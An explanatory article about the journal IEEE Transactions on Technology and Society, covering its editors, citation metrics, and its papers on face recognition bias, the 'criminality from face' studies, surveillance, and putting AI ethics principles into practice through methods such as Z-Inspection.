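# IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society: Its Papers on AI Ethics and Governance

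## What is the journal, and which of its AI papers are cited most?

*IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* is a quarterly, peer-reviewed journal about how technology affects people and institutions, and how they shape technology in turn. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body for engineers, publishes it online through its Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT). The first issue, published in March 2020, included a study of how the accuracy of face recognition varies with race and skin tone, and a paper with two frameworks for the ethical design of artificial intelligence. AI has remained a leading subject since. When the editors reviewed the journal's record in January 2024, its two most cited papers were about biometrics (the automatic recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily traits) and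 bias.

### Publisher, scope and editors

SSIT had published the *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* since 1982, but its board thought that a society without a research-level "transactions" title fell short of its mission, according to *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS* (Michael, Abbas and Roussos, 2023). Discussions about starting one began in 2016. Katina Michael, then editor of the Magazine, led the work on the proposal, and a market survey of IEEE's readers followed in 2018. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society and the IEEE Computer Society co-sponsor the journal.

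The editors distinguish the journal from the Magazine by requiring journal articles to contain a theory, a theoretical framework, an extension of one, or a new application of one. They also ask for a recognised method, encourage primary evidence, and want outcomes that somebody can act on, such as a design change or a policy recommendation. They welcome advocacy if evidence supports it. In practice the theory requirement is loose, since "a new application of theory" covers a great deal. The journal has published measurement studies, literature surveys, legal essays and the proceedings of a workshop, so readers can infer little about the kind of evidence a paper offers from its publication there.

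Michael was the founding Editor-in-Chief and served two three-year terms, to the end of 2025. Roba Abbas of the University of Wollongong joined her as Co-Editor-in-Chief on May 9, 2023. IEEE SSIT attributed the shared role to rising submissions and the international growth of its publications. In January 2026, George Roussos, a professor of pervasive computing at Birkbeck, University of London, became Editor-in-Chief, and the psychologist Jordan Richard Schoenherr became Co-Editor-in-Chief. Both were already senior editors of the journal, and their term runs to 2028. IEEE SSIT had announced the appointments in *New EIC/Co-EIC of IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society Appointed* (2025).

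By the end of 2023 the journal had published 16 issues, with 112 articles on 1,092 pages. Michael, Abbas and Roussos include editorials and calls for submissions in the 112, so there were fewer research papers. The journal had also produced 11 special issues, which are issues or parts of issues on a single theme. "Ethics" was an index term for 37 of the articles and "AI" for 36, about a third each, while "facial recognition" was one for 10.

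### The special issues on AI

The 2020 volume had no special issues, but AI soon became their usual theme. The table lists the issues, or parts of issues, that IEEE SSIT's contents pages present under an AI theme. The first entry comes from IEEE SSIT's *Access Volume 2, Issue 4, 2021* (2021), and the rest come from its *2022 Issues*, *2023 Issues*, *2024 Issues* and *2025 Issues*. The last column shows who signed the introduction, usually the guest editors.

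| Issue | Theme | Introduction signed by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Soft law governance of AI | Gutierrez, Marchant, K. Michael |
| March 2022 | Biometrics and AI bias | K. Michael, Abbas, Jayashree, Bandara, Aloudat |
| June 2022 | Machine learning and the concentration of power | Abbas, K. Michael, M. G. Michael, Perakslis, Pitt |
| March 2023 | Designing ethical AI with a human-centred approach | Schoenherr, Abbas, K. Michael, Rivas, Anderson |
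| June 2023 | AI in cybersecurity | Taddeo, Jones, Abbas, Vogel, K. Michael |
| March 2024 | Responsibility in human–AI interactions | Nabavi, Nicholls, Roussos |
| June 2024 | Generative AI, ingenuity and law | K. Michael, Carvalko, Andrews, Batley |
| September 2025 | AI, empathy and people | Vaid, Puntoni, Honig, K. Michael |
| December 2025 | AI, value and the future of work | James, Schiff, Love, Mareels, Schmitt, Adamson |

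Anyone looking up the last of these may find the wrong date. IEEE SSIT's *Browse Recent Transactions on Technology and Society Contents* (2026), a web page from July 2026, dates volume 6, issue 4 to December 2026, but the printed header of the issue's editorial, *Extraction by Design* (2025), gives the date as December 2025.

The first two issues of 2026 both include a lot of work on AI, though neither has AI as its declared theme. For March, IEEE SSIT's *2026 Issues* lists a guest editorial by Dragutin Petkovic on generative AI and a meta-analysis of whether explaining an AI system's outputs is associated with more trust in the system. The June issue, on "human-centric digital realities", includes a framework for governing AI.

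The same few names recur in the table's last column and among the authors. The eight AI-themed issues from March 2022 to December 2025 contain eight introductions and 46 papers under their special headings. Seven of the 46 papers have an author who has led the journal at some point up to 2026 or who signed the introduction to the same issue. Michael co-wrote three of them and Schoenherr one. Joseph Carvalko wrote one for the issue on generative AI and law that he introduced, and guest editors of the issue on work co-wrote two more. With the introductions, that makes 15 of 54 items, or a little over a quarter. The count would be higher if it included associate editors such as Tamara Bonaci, who co-wrote a privacy study of apps for women's health in the June 2022 issue.

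Overlap of this kind is common in a small interdisciplinary field, and an editor's name on a paper is no evidence that the paper is weak. Journals normally pass such a manuscript to a different editor. The overlap does affect counts of articles and citations, however. An introduction summarises other people's papers and reports no new research, so a tally of "AI articles" that includes introductions overstates how much research the journal has published. Editorials also add to citation counts. The four-year editorial alone cites five earlier pieces in the journal by or about its editors, and a database that counts every reference will add a citation to each.

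### What the citation figures measure

A paper's citation count is the number of later works that list it as a reference. It measures attention, and a citation counts the same whether the later work builds on the paper, attacks it or mentions it in passing. Citation counts mostly leave out use outside the scholarly literature, for instance by a regulator or a product team. They also differ between databases, because each database covers a different set of publications. Two papers' counts are comparable only if they come from the same database on the same day.

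The journal was among ten IEEE titles that received their first impact factor in June 2026 (IEEE, 2026), when Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science database, released its figures for 2025. IEEE SSIT's *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society Achieves Top-Tier Global Metrics* (2026) gives the figure as 5.9 and places the journal in the first quartile and the top 5% of its field. An impact factor describes a journal rather than a single paper. It is the number of citations in a given year to items the journal published in the previous two years, divided by the number of articles it published in those two years. The same announcement gives a CiteScore of 10.5, the equivalent measure from the rival database Scopus, which is higher partly because it covers four years.

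These are strong numbers for a journal in its seventh year, but they don't reflect citations to its best-known papers. The 2025 impact factor counts only citations to papers from 2023 and 2024, so citations to the 2020 face recognition studies don't affect it. It may cover even fewer papers, because IEEE SSIT's *Congratulations IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* reports that Web of Science includes only articles published after 2023. It is therefore unclear to what extent the 2023 papers were counted. Indexing reflects Clarivate's judgement of a journal's editorial practice. Clarivate admits journals to its Emerging Sources Citation Index if they meet 24 quality criteria, which fewer than 20% of submitted journals do.

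Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile* (2026) applies nearly the same two-year formula to OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and gets 4.2 instead of 5.9. OpenAlex counts covers, tables of contents and similar matter as works, which enlarges the denominator. These items made up 21.4% of the journal's records from 2021 to 2024. If the same share holds for 2023 and 2024, excluding them raises 4.2 to about 5.3, which closes most of the gap. The discrepancy in records is especially large for the first volume. OpenAlex has 36 records for 2020, while the contents lists in IEEE SSIT's *2020 Issues* show 14 papers and four editorials.

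Both figures are averages, which a few heavily cited papers can raise. Journal Metrics provides a partial check. The median work from 2021–2024 received 2.11 times the citations expected for its field, year and type, so the journal's standing does not depend on a few highly cited papers. It does have many of them, though, with 66 of 201 works in the most cited 10% of comparable works worldwide and 11 in the top 1%.

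### The most cited papers

The editors used Scopus for their January 2024 ranking. They wrote that the two most cited works "pertain to themes of biometrics, [AI/algorithmic] bias, and facial recognition". Only a few papers in the first four volumes fit that description. In 2020, the first issue included the face recognition study by K. S. Krishnapriya and colleagues, and the second included a survey of demographic bias in biometrics by Pawel Drozdowski and colleagues. Philipp Terhörst and colleagues published a study of face recognition biases beyond demographics in 2022, and Shruti Nagpal and colleagues published one on in-group bias in 2023. The two papers from 2020 are the most likely pair, if only because they had by far the longest to collect citations.

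Scopus did not yet index the journal in January 2024; Michael announced its inclusion only around the time she handed over to her successors. That month's citation counts therefore probably came from the reference lists of publications that Scopus did cover, and would have missed citations between the journal's own papers.

The editors add that the top three "cited" articles on IEEE Xplore, IEEE's online library, are about artificial intelligence. Their table ranks articles by downloads and views, so it is better read as a sign of what people open. If so, general AI papers draw the most readers and the biometrics papers the most citations. Biometrics is a small part of the journal's output, with only four works from 2021 to 2024 assigned to biometric identification by OpenAlex, compared with 35 on the ethics and social impacts of AI, the journal's largest topic there. One plausible reason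 the biometrics papers are cited more is that the field has a large engineering literature, in which any new paper on bias needs to cite a survey and a few measurements.

In October 2026, the journal's h-index in OpenAlex was 31, meaning that its 31 most-cited works had at least 31 citations each.

Every citation ranking is distorted by age, because older papers have had longer to be cited. The next table lists ten of the journal's AI papers in order of publication and shows how many months each had been in print at the editors' snapshot and at the end of 2026.

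| Paper | Authors | Issue | Months by January 2024 | Months by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition accuracy, race and skin tone | Krishnapriya and colleagues | March 2020 | 46 | 81 |
| Two frameworks for responsible AI | Peters, Vold, Robinson, Calvo | March 2020 | 46 | 81 |
| Demographic bias in biometrics | Drozdowski and colleagues | June 2020 | 43 | 78 |
| Design lessons from AI's two grand goals | Shneiderman | June 2020 | 43 | 78 |
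| Deepfakes in digital media | Karnouskos | September 2020 | 40 | 75 |
| The "criminality from face" illusion | Bowyer, King, Scheirer, Vangara | December 2020 | 37 | 72 |
| AI certification | Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp, Schuett, Baum | December 2021 | 25 | 60 |
| Face recognition biases beyond demographics | Terhörst and colleagues | March 2022 | 22 | 57 |
| AI ethics principles in practice | Sanderson and colleagues | June 2023 | 7 | 42 |
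| Whom people blame when AI fails | Schoenherr, Thomson | March 2024 | not yet out | 33 |

The biometrics survey by Drozdowski and colleagues appeared exactly three years before the study of ethics principles by Conrad Sanderson and colleagues. In January 2024, the survey had been in print for 43 months and the ethics study for seven. With a hypothetical 100 citations at that point, the survey would have averaged 2.3 a month. The ethics study would have matched that rate with 16 citations, but it would still have been far down a ranking by total citations. By December 2026, the ethics study is 42 months old and the survey 78, so the ethics study needs 54 citations for every 100 of the survey's to match its monthly rate.

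Even the citation rate is approximate, because IEEE posts papers online before assigning them to an issue. One paper in the December 2023 issue, on social media and water quality, had been online since July 2022, 17 months earlier. For a paper that has been in print for seven months, that head start would more than triple the time it had to attract citations. New papers are also at a disadvantage because the studies that cite them take a year or more to appear. A low count in the January 2024 ranking therefore provides almost no information about papers from 2023 onward.

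## What did its papers find about face recognition, bias and surveillance?

The two papers that are probably the journal's most cited, from March and June 2020, both examine why face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. K. S. Krishnapriya and colleagues compared African-American and Caucasian mugshots and found no clear support for the popular explanation that darker skin causes the differences. Pawel Drozdowski and colleagues surveyed the wider research. Later papers in the journal examined traits such as hairstyle, or argued that work on bias misses a deeper problem. Face recognition has become far more accurate since 2020, but results that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presented in June 2026 include an algorithm whose false match rate was over 200 times higher for one group than for another.

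### How one threshold produces unequal errors

A face recognition algorithm converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system treats two photographs as showing the same person if their score reaches it. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold. A false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it.

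In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 60. The scores below come from two groups, with five pairs of each kind per group.

| Group | Scores for different people | Scores for the same person | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 30, 40, 52, 65 | 45, 55, 70, 80, 90 | 1 in 5 | 2 in 5 |
| B | 30, 40, 50, 62, 75 | 55, 65, 80, 90, 100 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 |

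Every score in group B is ten points higher than its counterpart in group A, so group B has twice as many false matches and half as many false non-matches. If the operator raised the threshold to 70 for group B alone, its error rates would equal group A's. The algorithm tells people apart equally well in both groups, and the gap arises only because they share a threshold. Real systems usually have to use one threshold for everyone because, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains, they normally cannot adjust to whoever is in the photograph.

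Which group is worse off depends on how face recognition is used. A false non-match at an office door makes somebody try again. A false match on a phone lets a stranger unlock it, and in a police search it can make an innocent person a suspect.

### Race, skin tone and false matches

In *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race and Skin Tone* (2020), Krishnapriya and four co-authors found the same pattern in real photographs. They tested two neural networks, ArcFace and VGGFace2, on MORPH, a research collection of mugshots. At a fixed threshold, the African-American images had a higher false match rate, while the Caucasian images had a higher false non-match rate. Other researchers can obtain the photographs and both networks to check the result.

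*Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) tested four algorithms on 42,620 images of 10,350 African-American subjects and 10,611 images of 2,769 Caucasian subjects. All four gave higher match scores to African Americans, both when two images showed the same person and when they showed different people. For one algorithm, the researchers also measured the separation between same-person and different-person scores, which was nearly equal for the two groups, at 6.69 for African Americans and 6.59 for Caucasians. They estimated that this algorithm's training data contained five or six times as many Caucasians as African Americans. An unbalanced training set therefore need not make an algorithm worse at telling members of the smaller group apart, although it might still shift their scores.

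The 2019 paper also criticises the usual accuracy chart, the ROC curve, which compares groups at equal false match rates and therefore at different thresholds. At a fixed threshold, errors differed between the groups in the same way for all four algorithms. On the ROC curves, however, two algorithms did better with Caucasian faces and two with African-American faces, so someone using only those curves could have reported bias against either group.

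The 2020 study tested skin tone separately from race by using only images of African-American men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a chapter from the same collaboration, describes the procedure. The researchers took image pairs of different men from the middle of the score range, where false matches do not happen, and from the top, just above the score that gives one false match in 10,000 comparisons. Three people then rated the skin tone in each image from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and at least two of them agreed on 93% to 96% of the images. If darker skin caused false matches, darker skin tones should have been more common at the top, but the mix of tones hardly differed between the two parts for either network. A second experiment, with colour-corrected photographs, six raters and an automated measure of tone, gave the same result.

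This is a neat design, but it answers a narrow question. Almost none of the images fell into the two lightest categories, so the test compared medium skin with dark skin. It covered only men, from a single collection, and only false matches. There is some evidence that skin tone also affects how often systems fail to match two images of the same person. The chapter cites a study by Cook and colleagues in which darker skin was associated with lower similarity scores for such pairs. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) adds that measured skin reflectance predicted those scores better than self-reported race did. Skin tone is also hard to measure from a photograph. For one person with 150 images, the automated ratings lay mostly between I and III before colour correction and between III and V after it.

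The laboratory continued to work on the subject. In *The CHROMA-FIT Dataset*, a 2024 workshop paper that shares two authors with the 2020 study, Pangelinan, Merino and colleagues wrote that face analysis tends to be less accurate for darker-skinned people and that researchers lack reliable data on skin tone. The 2020 result is best read as ruling out one simple explanation for one kind of error.

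Some later authors, including the journal's own editors, have cited the paper for more than that. *Biometrics and AI Bias* (Michael, Abbas and colleagues, 2022), the introduction to the March 2022 special issue, cites it for the statement that face recognition systems "struggle with skin tone". The experiment found no clear evidence that darker skin raises the false match rate, which is close to the opposite of that statement.

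### The 2020 survey and traits beyond demographics

Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020), in *Demographic Bias in Biometrics*, divide the field into studies that measure bias and studies that try to reduce it. They sort the measurement studies by bodily trait, the algorithm's task, and whether the researchers compared sexes, ages or races. They also borrow two useful terms from other researchers. "Differential performance" means that two groups' scores differ, like the ten-point shift above, and "differential outcomes" means that their error rates differ at a particular threshold.

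Of the 54 entries in their table of measurement studies, 39 are about faces. The most consistent result was lower accuracy for women, with more errors of both kinds. Results for race were less consistent and often depended on where the algorithm was developed. Algorithms from Asia recognised Asian faces more easily, while those from Europe recognised Caucasian faces more easily. Many of the studies reported only overall accuracy, which hides any trade-off between the two kinds of error.

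Methods for reducing bias are mostly of two kinds. Some change the training, for instance by balancing the data or adding synthetic faces. Others use a different algorithm or threshold for each group, as in raising group B's threshold to 70. The second kind requires knowing which group a person belongs to. If another algorithm has to predict the group, its mistakes can lead the system to use the wrong algorithm or threshold, and the survey reports that commercial programs for classifying faces did worst with dark-skinned women.

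Drozdowski and colleagues list seven gaps in the research. Few researchers had separated the effect of demographics from that of lighting, pose or accessories, and few had looked at combinations such as race and sex together. All the datasets built for studying bias contained faces, and none covered fingerprints or irises. There were almost no independent benchmarks outside NIST. The field also lacked theory, proofs that the remedies work, and research on how human biases affect the design and use of these systems. The paper also cautions that if an algorithm hardly ever errs, a large relative difference between groups can be negligible in absolute terms. That is reasonable for unlocking a phone, but less so for a search through millions of faces, where even tiny error rates can produce many errors.

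The editors' 2022 introduction also cites the survey for the remark that not all biases are demographic, which is odd because the survey deliberately concentrates on demographic biases.

Philipp Terhörst and seven co-authors studied non-demographic bias in the same special issue. According to *Biometrics and AI Bias*, they tested two widely used models, FaceNet and ArcFace, against 47 attributes, using a public database with more than 120 million labels on 3.3 million face images. Many attributes unrelated to demographics strongly affected recognition, including accessories, hairstyle, hair colour, face shape and facial anomalies. These results show engineers where a model fails, but they are weaker evidence about causes because attributes are correlated. Hair length and make-up, for example, differ between men and women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*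 similarly names hairstyle conventions as something that could confuse comparisons between African Americans and Caucasians.

### Searching for one face among many

The experiments above mostly compare two photographs at a time, but police and shops often search for one face in a whole gallery. *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race and Skin Tone* warned that even a search that almost never misses a person who is in the gallery can raise concerns about false alarms for people who are not. Pangelinan and colleagues returned to this one-to-many search in the journal in 2024.

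The arithmetic explains the concern. In a talk by NIST's Patrick Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, the chance that a search produces at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate for a single comparison and N the number of people in the gallery. For small values this is about N times FMR. Grother's example is a casino that checks its visitors against 500 known cheats with a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm, and 10,000 visitors produce about five false alarms a day. (Some algorithms do not follow the formula, and their false alarms stay roughly constant as the gallery grows.)

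Differences in false match rates between groups multiply in the same way. Grother imagines a gallery with 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. After 1,000 searches for people from each group, the first group has about 200 false alarms and the second has eight.

NIST has measured such differences itself. One algorithm, submitted by Innovatrics in March 2023, had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. All three rates use the same threshold, and each comparison was between two people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

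NIST's December 2025 guide describes tests of one-to-many search on a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions. In one result, false alarms were about 200 times more common for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. In another, they were about 19 times more common for West African women. These ratios partly reflect the gallery's makeup. It held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which inflates the first ratio, but fewer than half as many West African women, so the second probably understates the difference in underlying match rates. The guide also includes a result in which no group had more than three times the false alarms of Eastern European women. Large gaps therefore depend on the algorithm, and a buyer can avoid them.

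The overall pattern resembles the one NIST reported in 2019, when false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to over 100, and false negative rates by factors below 3. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the two errors have different causes. False positives, or false matches, happen mainly because faces resemble each other. Their rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs, which can happen when the training data include too few people from a group. False negatives, or false non-matches, depend heavily on photography, and a camera that under-exposes dark skin will cause more of them. This fits the skin tone research fairly well, since the evidence for an effect of dark skin concerned same-person scores and the experiment that found no effect concerned false matches.

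Face recognition has improved a great deal overall. In a 2026 test, Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other faces, and algorithms ranked it first when searching with a full-profile photograph of him. But surveillance cameras often record tiny, blurred faces, and Grother shows that very low resolution can itself produce high similarity scores between different people.

### The "criminality from face" studies

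*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) is the journal's best-known criticism of a use of face analysis. Walter Scheirer wrote it with three of the five researchers from the skin tone study. It responds to three claims that software could tell criminals from other people by their faces. Wu and Zhang reported 89.5% accuracy in 2016, Hashemi and Hall reported 97% in the *Journal of Big Data* in 2020, and Harrisburg University promised 80% accuracy "with no racial bias" in a 2020 press release.

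Their main objection is that the "criminal" and "non-criminal" photographs came from different sources. Hashemi and Hall took all their "criminal" faces from one NIST collection of printed mugshots, digitised with a single model of camera, and all their "non-criminal" faces from five other collections of live photographs. The mugshots had always been greyscale, while the researchers had converted the other photographs from colour, and the file formats also differed. A neural network will use any consistent difference between two sets of images, so it could reach 97% accuracy without learning anything about faces. Wu and Zhang had the same problem, because their photographs of 730 criminals came from police departments and public wanted notices, while a program collected those of 1,126 non-criminals from the internet. Mugshots also don't show that someone committed a crime, since US police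 take them on arrest.

Bowyer and colleagues then showed how easily this can happen. They trained a simple classifier on 60% of a set of images made up of 1,721 mugshots from the NIST collection and 1,721 faces from the standard research dataset Labeled Faces in the Wild. It told the two collections apart with 95.9% accuracy on the remaining 40%. When they applied it to 689 portraits from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, it labelled 63% of them criminal. The experiment cannot prove that Hashemi and Hall's network relied on the same shortcuts, but it removes any reason to take the 97% as evidence about criminality. Bowyer and colleagues propose that reviewers reject any paper in which images with different labels come entirely from different sources.

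The paper also argues, more ambitiously, that no such algorithm could ever work. A developer with photographs of one man before he thinks of a crime, after he plans it, after he commits it, during his sentence and after his release would have to decide which to label "criminal". Every choice implies something absurd, such as that a conviction alters the face. What counts as a crime also changes with time and place, as marijuana laws do. This is a persuasive argument against treating criminality as a fixed trait that a face displays. It doesn't quite rule out a weak statistical link between appearance and conviction, which could exist if judges and juries treat people with certain faces more harshly. The paper itself mentions a Cornell study, based on photographs from a single source, in which people could guess convictions slightly better than chance, though the study's author thought that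 context beyond the face was probably a significant factor.

Hashemi and Hall agreed to retract their paper while the journal was still reviewing the one by Bowyer and colleagues, and Harrisburg University took down its press release. Wu and Zhang (2016) had defended their work against earlier critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, maintaining that classifiers "are able to make reliable inference on criminality". They relied partly on another Cornell study, by Valla and colleagues. According to Bowyer and colleagues, that study repeated the flaw by mixing mugshots with campus photographs of students. The 2022 editors cited the Bowyer paper in the journal when they suggested that reading criminality from a face may be the most extreme form of bias.

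### Surveillance, and the limits of measuring bias

Bowyer and colleagues did not think accuracy would make this kind of technology acceptable. Their example is a camera that the Chinese company Hikvision advertised in 2019 as able to distinguish Uyghurs from Han Chinese. Such a system may well work, and its harm comes from what it lets the police do.

In *AI and Blackness*, published in the March 2022 special issue, Christopher Dancy and Khalil Saucier argue that AI ethics must move beyond bias and representation. They examine the assumptions about race and humanity on which people design AI systems. Their evidence is an audit of ConceptNet, an open database of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Such an audit can reveal what associations about Black people a system might inherit, but not how often a face recognition algorithm confuses two Black women, which matters to anyone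 facing arrest after a false match.

The error studies have the opposite weakness, as Grother's arithmetic shows. The number of false alarms in a group depends on the false match rate, how many of its members are in the gallery, and how often operators search for people like them. A better algorithm changes only the false match rate. If police arrest and photograph one group more than another, its members will suffer more false alarms even when the false match rates are identical. Dancy and Saucier are therefore right that equal accuracy would not be enough, although it would prevent some of the harm.

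By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests had been made in the United States after face recognition errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Officers could have caught the mistake by watching the video, whatever the algorithm's error rate. Federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition to look for shoplifters, noting that its system had produced more false positives at stores in mainly Black and Asian communities.

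For the same special issue, Sara Katsanis and nine co-authors surveyed over 4,000 US adults about six types of biometrics. According to Michael and colleagues' summary, people's backgrounds did not influence their views in any obvious way, and the researchers called for interviews and similar methods to learn which settings and users of the technology make people uncomfortable. The journal has also published work on other forms of monitoring, including a case study of traffic technology in Seattle by Spiess (2021) and a paper by Hajric and colleagues (2025) on emotion recognition at work, which the EU's AI Act prohibits except for medical or safety reasons.

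## How did its authors try to put AI ethics principles into practice?

By mid-2019, governments, companies and campaign groups had published more than a hundred statements of AI ethics principles, such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Authors in the journal have compared these statements, proposed ways to bring ethics into design work, and assembled teams of experts to examine real AI systems. Their most developed method is Z-Inspection, which its inventors introduced in the journal in 2021. A large team applied it to software that scores lung damage in COVID-19 patients and identified over 50 issues. The most basic was that nobody had shown the software benefited patients. The team reported no changes to the software as a result.

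### What the published principles cover

Early reviews of AI ethics principles mostly focused on agreement. Jobin and colleagues found that transparency, fairness, privacy and a few other concerns recurred across 84 documents, and Floridi and Cowls reduced 47 principles to five. But organisations that endorse fairness can still disagree about how much it matters or who has to provide it, so *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) looked for differences between governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

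They started with 224 candidate documents and kept 112 from 25 countries. The documents they kept dated from January 2016 to July 2019 and dealt substantially with both AI and ethics. They left out academic papers, opinion pieces and speeches, as well as documents on broader subjects, such as data ethics, or narrower ones, such as self-driving cars. They counted universities and professional associations as NGOs.

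Two researchers read each document and scored it on 25 topics. A topic got 0 if it was absent, 1 if the document mentioned it in passing, and 2 if the discussion was substantive. In a one-page code of ethics, a single clear sentence could be enough for a 2, so short documents did not automatically score badly. The researchers also rated how openly each organisation had drafted its document and how closely the document engaged with particular laws.

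| | Public sector | NGOs | Private sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average number of topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score across all 25 topics | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Share that discussed a law in detail | over half | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 5 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

About three-quarters of the public documents came from a semi-open or participatory process, while about three-quarters of the private ones came from a closed process. Documents with less participation also tended to cover fewer topics, but Schiff and colleagues say this correlation cannot establish a cause.

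The private sector's lower average score mostly reflects the smaller number of topics its documents covered, rather than shallower treatment of each one. An average of 0.76 across 25 topics makes 19 points, or about 1.6 for each of the 12 topics that a typical private document raised. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for public documents and 1.6 for NGOs. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the gap nearly disappears when they leave out absent topics, although their main text suggests that companies' engagement may be more superficial. Companies also wrote much shorter documents, which could explain part of the difference in breadth.

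Governments, NGOs and companies all gave prominence to social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability, which supports the earlier reviews. Governments also emphasised unemployment and economic growth. NGOs paid more attention than companies to accountability, misuse and misinformation. Companies concentrated on problems they could present as having technical solutions, such as biased algorithms, and said less about their own business practices. Schiff and colleagues are suspicious of governments as well as companies, and found that governments were often more open than companies about putting economic goals first.

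The sample included only documents available in English or in an adequate translation, and most came from high-income countries. It also ended more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence, psychological effects and relationships between people and robots were among the least discussed topics, but they might rank quite differently in a sample from 2026. More fundamentally, a document is poor evidence of what an organisation does. The researchers considered recording whether organisations planned to monitor their own compliance, but found the documents hardly ever discussed it.

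### Bringing principles into design

Peters, Vold and colleagues had proposed a remedy in the journal's first issue, in March 2020. One of their two frameworks adds ethical analysis to the ordinary stages of design, so that a team considers possible harms before it finishes the product. The other has designers consider a technology's effects at several levels, from the screen and the immediate task to the user's wider life and society. An app that is pleasant to use may still do badly at another level, for instance by taking up time that its users would rather spend with other people. Peters and colleagues tried the frameworks on online therapy for mental health problems.

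In 2023, Sanderson and colleagues interviewed researchers and engineers who design and develop AI at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about how the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles fitted their work. The interviews revealed tensions and trade-offs between the principles, and the list gives developers no way to resolve them. All the interviewees worked for one public research agency, so the results may not apply to companies, where commercial deadlines and customers add pressure.

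### Z-Inspection and the COVID-19 trial

In *Z-Inspection®*, Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues (2021) described what they believed was the first process for assessing trustworthy AI in practice. According to *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023), the process began when computer scientists tried to apply the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines to an actual system. They could test the system's technical properties but could not judge ethical questions or questions specific to the system's field, so they recruited people who could.

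The EU guidelines contain four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven more practical requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. The EU also provides a self-assessment checklist, but Vetter and colleagues found that many of its questions did not fit their cases. For example, much of the robustness section concerns cyberattacks, but their systems ran on devices with no internet connection.

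Z-Inspection has three phases, called set-up, assess and resolve. *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* (Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues, 2022) describes how these phases were applied to BS-Net, a system that engineers and radiologists in Brescia, Italy, built during the first wave of the pandemic. Radiologists at the city's public hospital were already rating chest X-rays with the Brixia score, which divides the lungs into six zones and gives each zone a rating from 0 (no abnormality) to 3. BS-Net estimates the six ratings, and the radiologist can accept or change them. The hospital introduced it experimentally in December 2020.

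During set-up, the organisers check for conflicts of interest, agree what will happen to the results, choose the experts and decide what the assessment will cover. For BS-Net they formed eight working groups, which included 21 technical experts, 18 radiologists and other doctors, eight ethicists and four legal experts. The developers also took part, since this was a self-assessment. Alberto Signoroni, first author of the paper that introduced BS-Net, co-wrote the assessment.

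**Assess.** The team and the developers described three possible uses of the system: its existing use in the hospital, a website for places with few radiologists, and the rating of old X-rays for research. Each group then wrote its own report independently before reading the others. This brought out problems that a purely technical review could easily have missed. For instance, the doctors pointed out that a collapsed lung needs urgent treatment but does not raise the Brixia score, so a low score could falsely reassure staff on a busy ward.

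The groups next matched each problem to the EU's principles and requirements. This gives people from different professions a common vocabulary, but it depends on judgement, and different groups often put the same problem under different requirements. Seven "mappers" had to merge more than 50 issues into a consistent list. The work was so laborious that the team wrote a language-processing program to find similar descriptions, as Vetter and colleagues report. The table shows the five problems the team considered most important.

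| Problem | Details | Main EU requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven clinical benefit | No clinical trial had shown that the system helped or that it did no harm | Robustness and safety |
| Patient data | A waiver had relaxed data protection rules, and it was unclear whether it still applied or whether the data were fully anonymous | Privacy; transparency |
| Lack of transparency | The score measures lung damage from any cause, and it was unclear whether patients knew that an AI system was involved | Robustness and safety; transparency |
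| Influence on radiologists | Radiologists saw the system's score before judging the X-ray themselves | Human oversight; accountability |
| Unrepresentative data | About 5,000 images came from one hospital, most of them from three of its nine types of X-ray machine | Fairness; robustness and safety |

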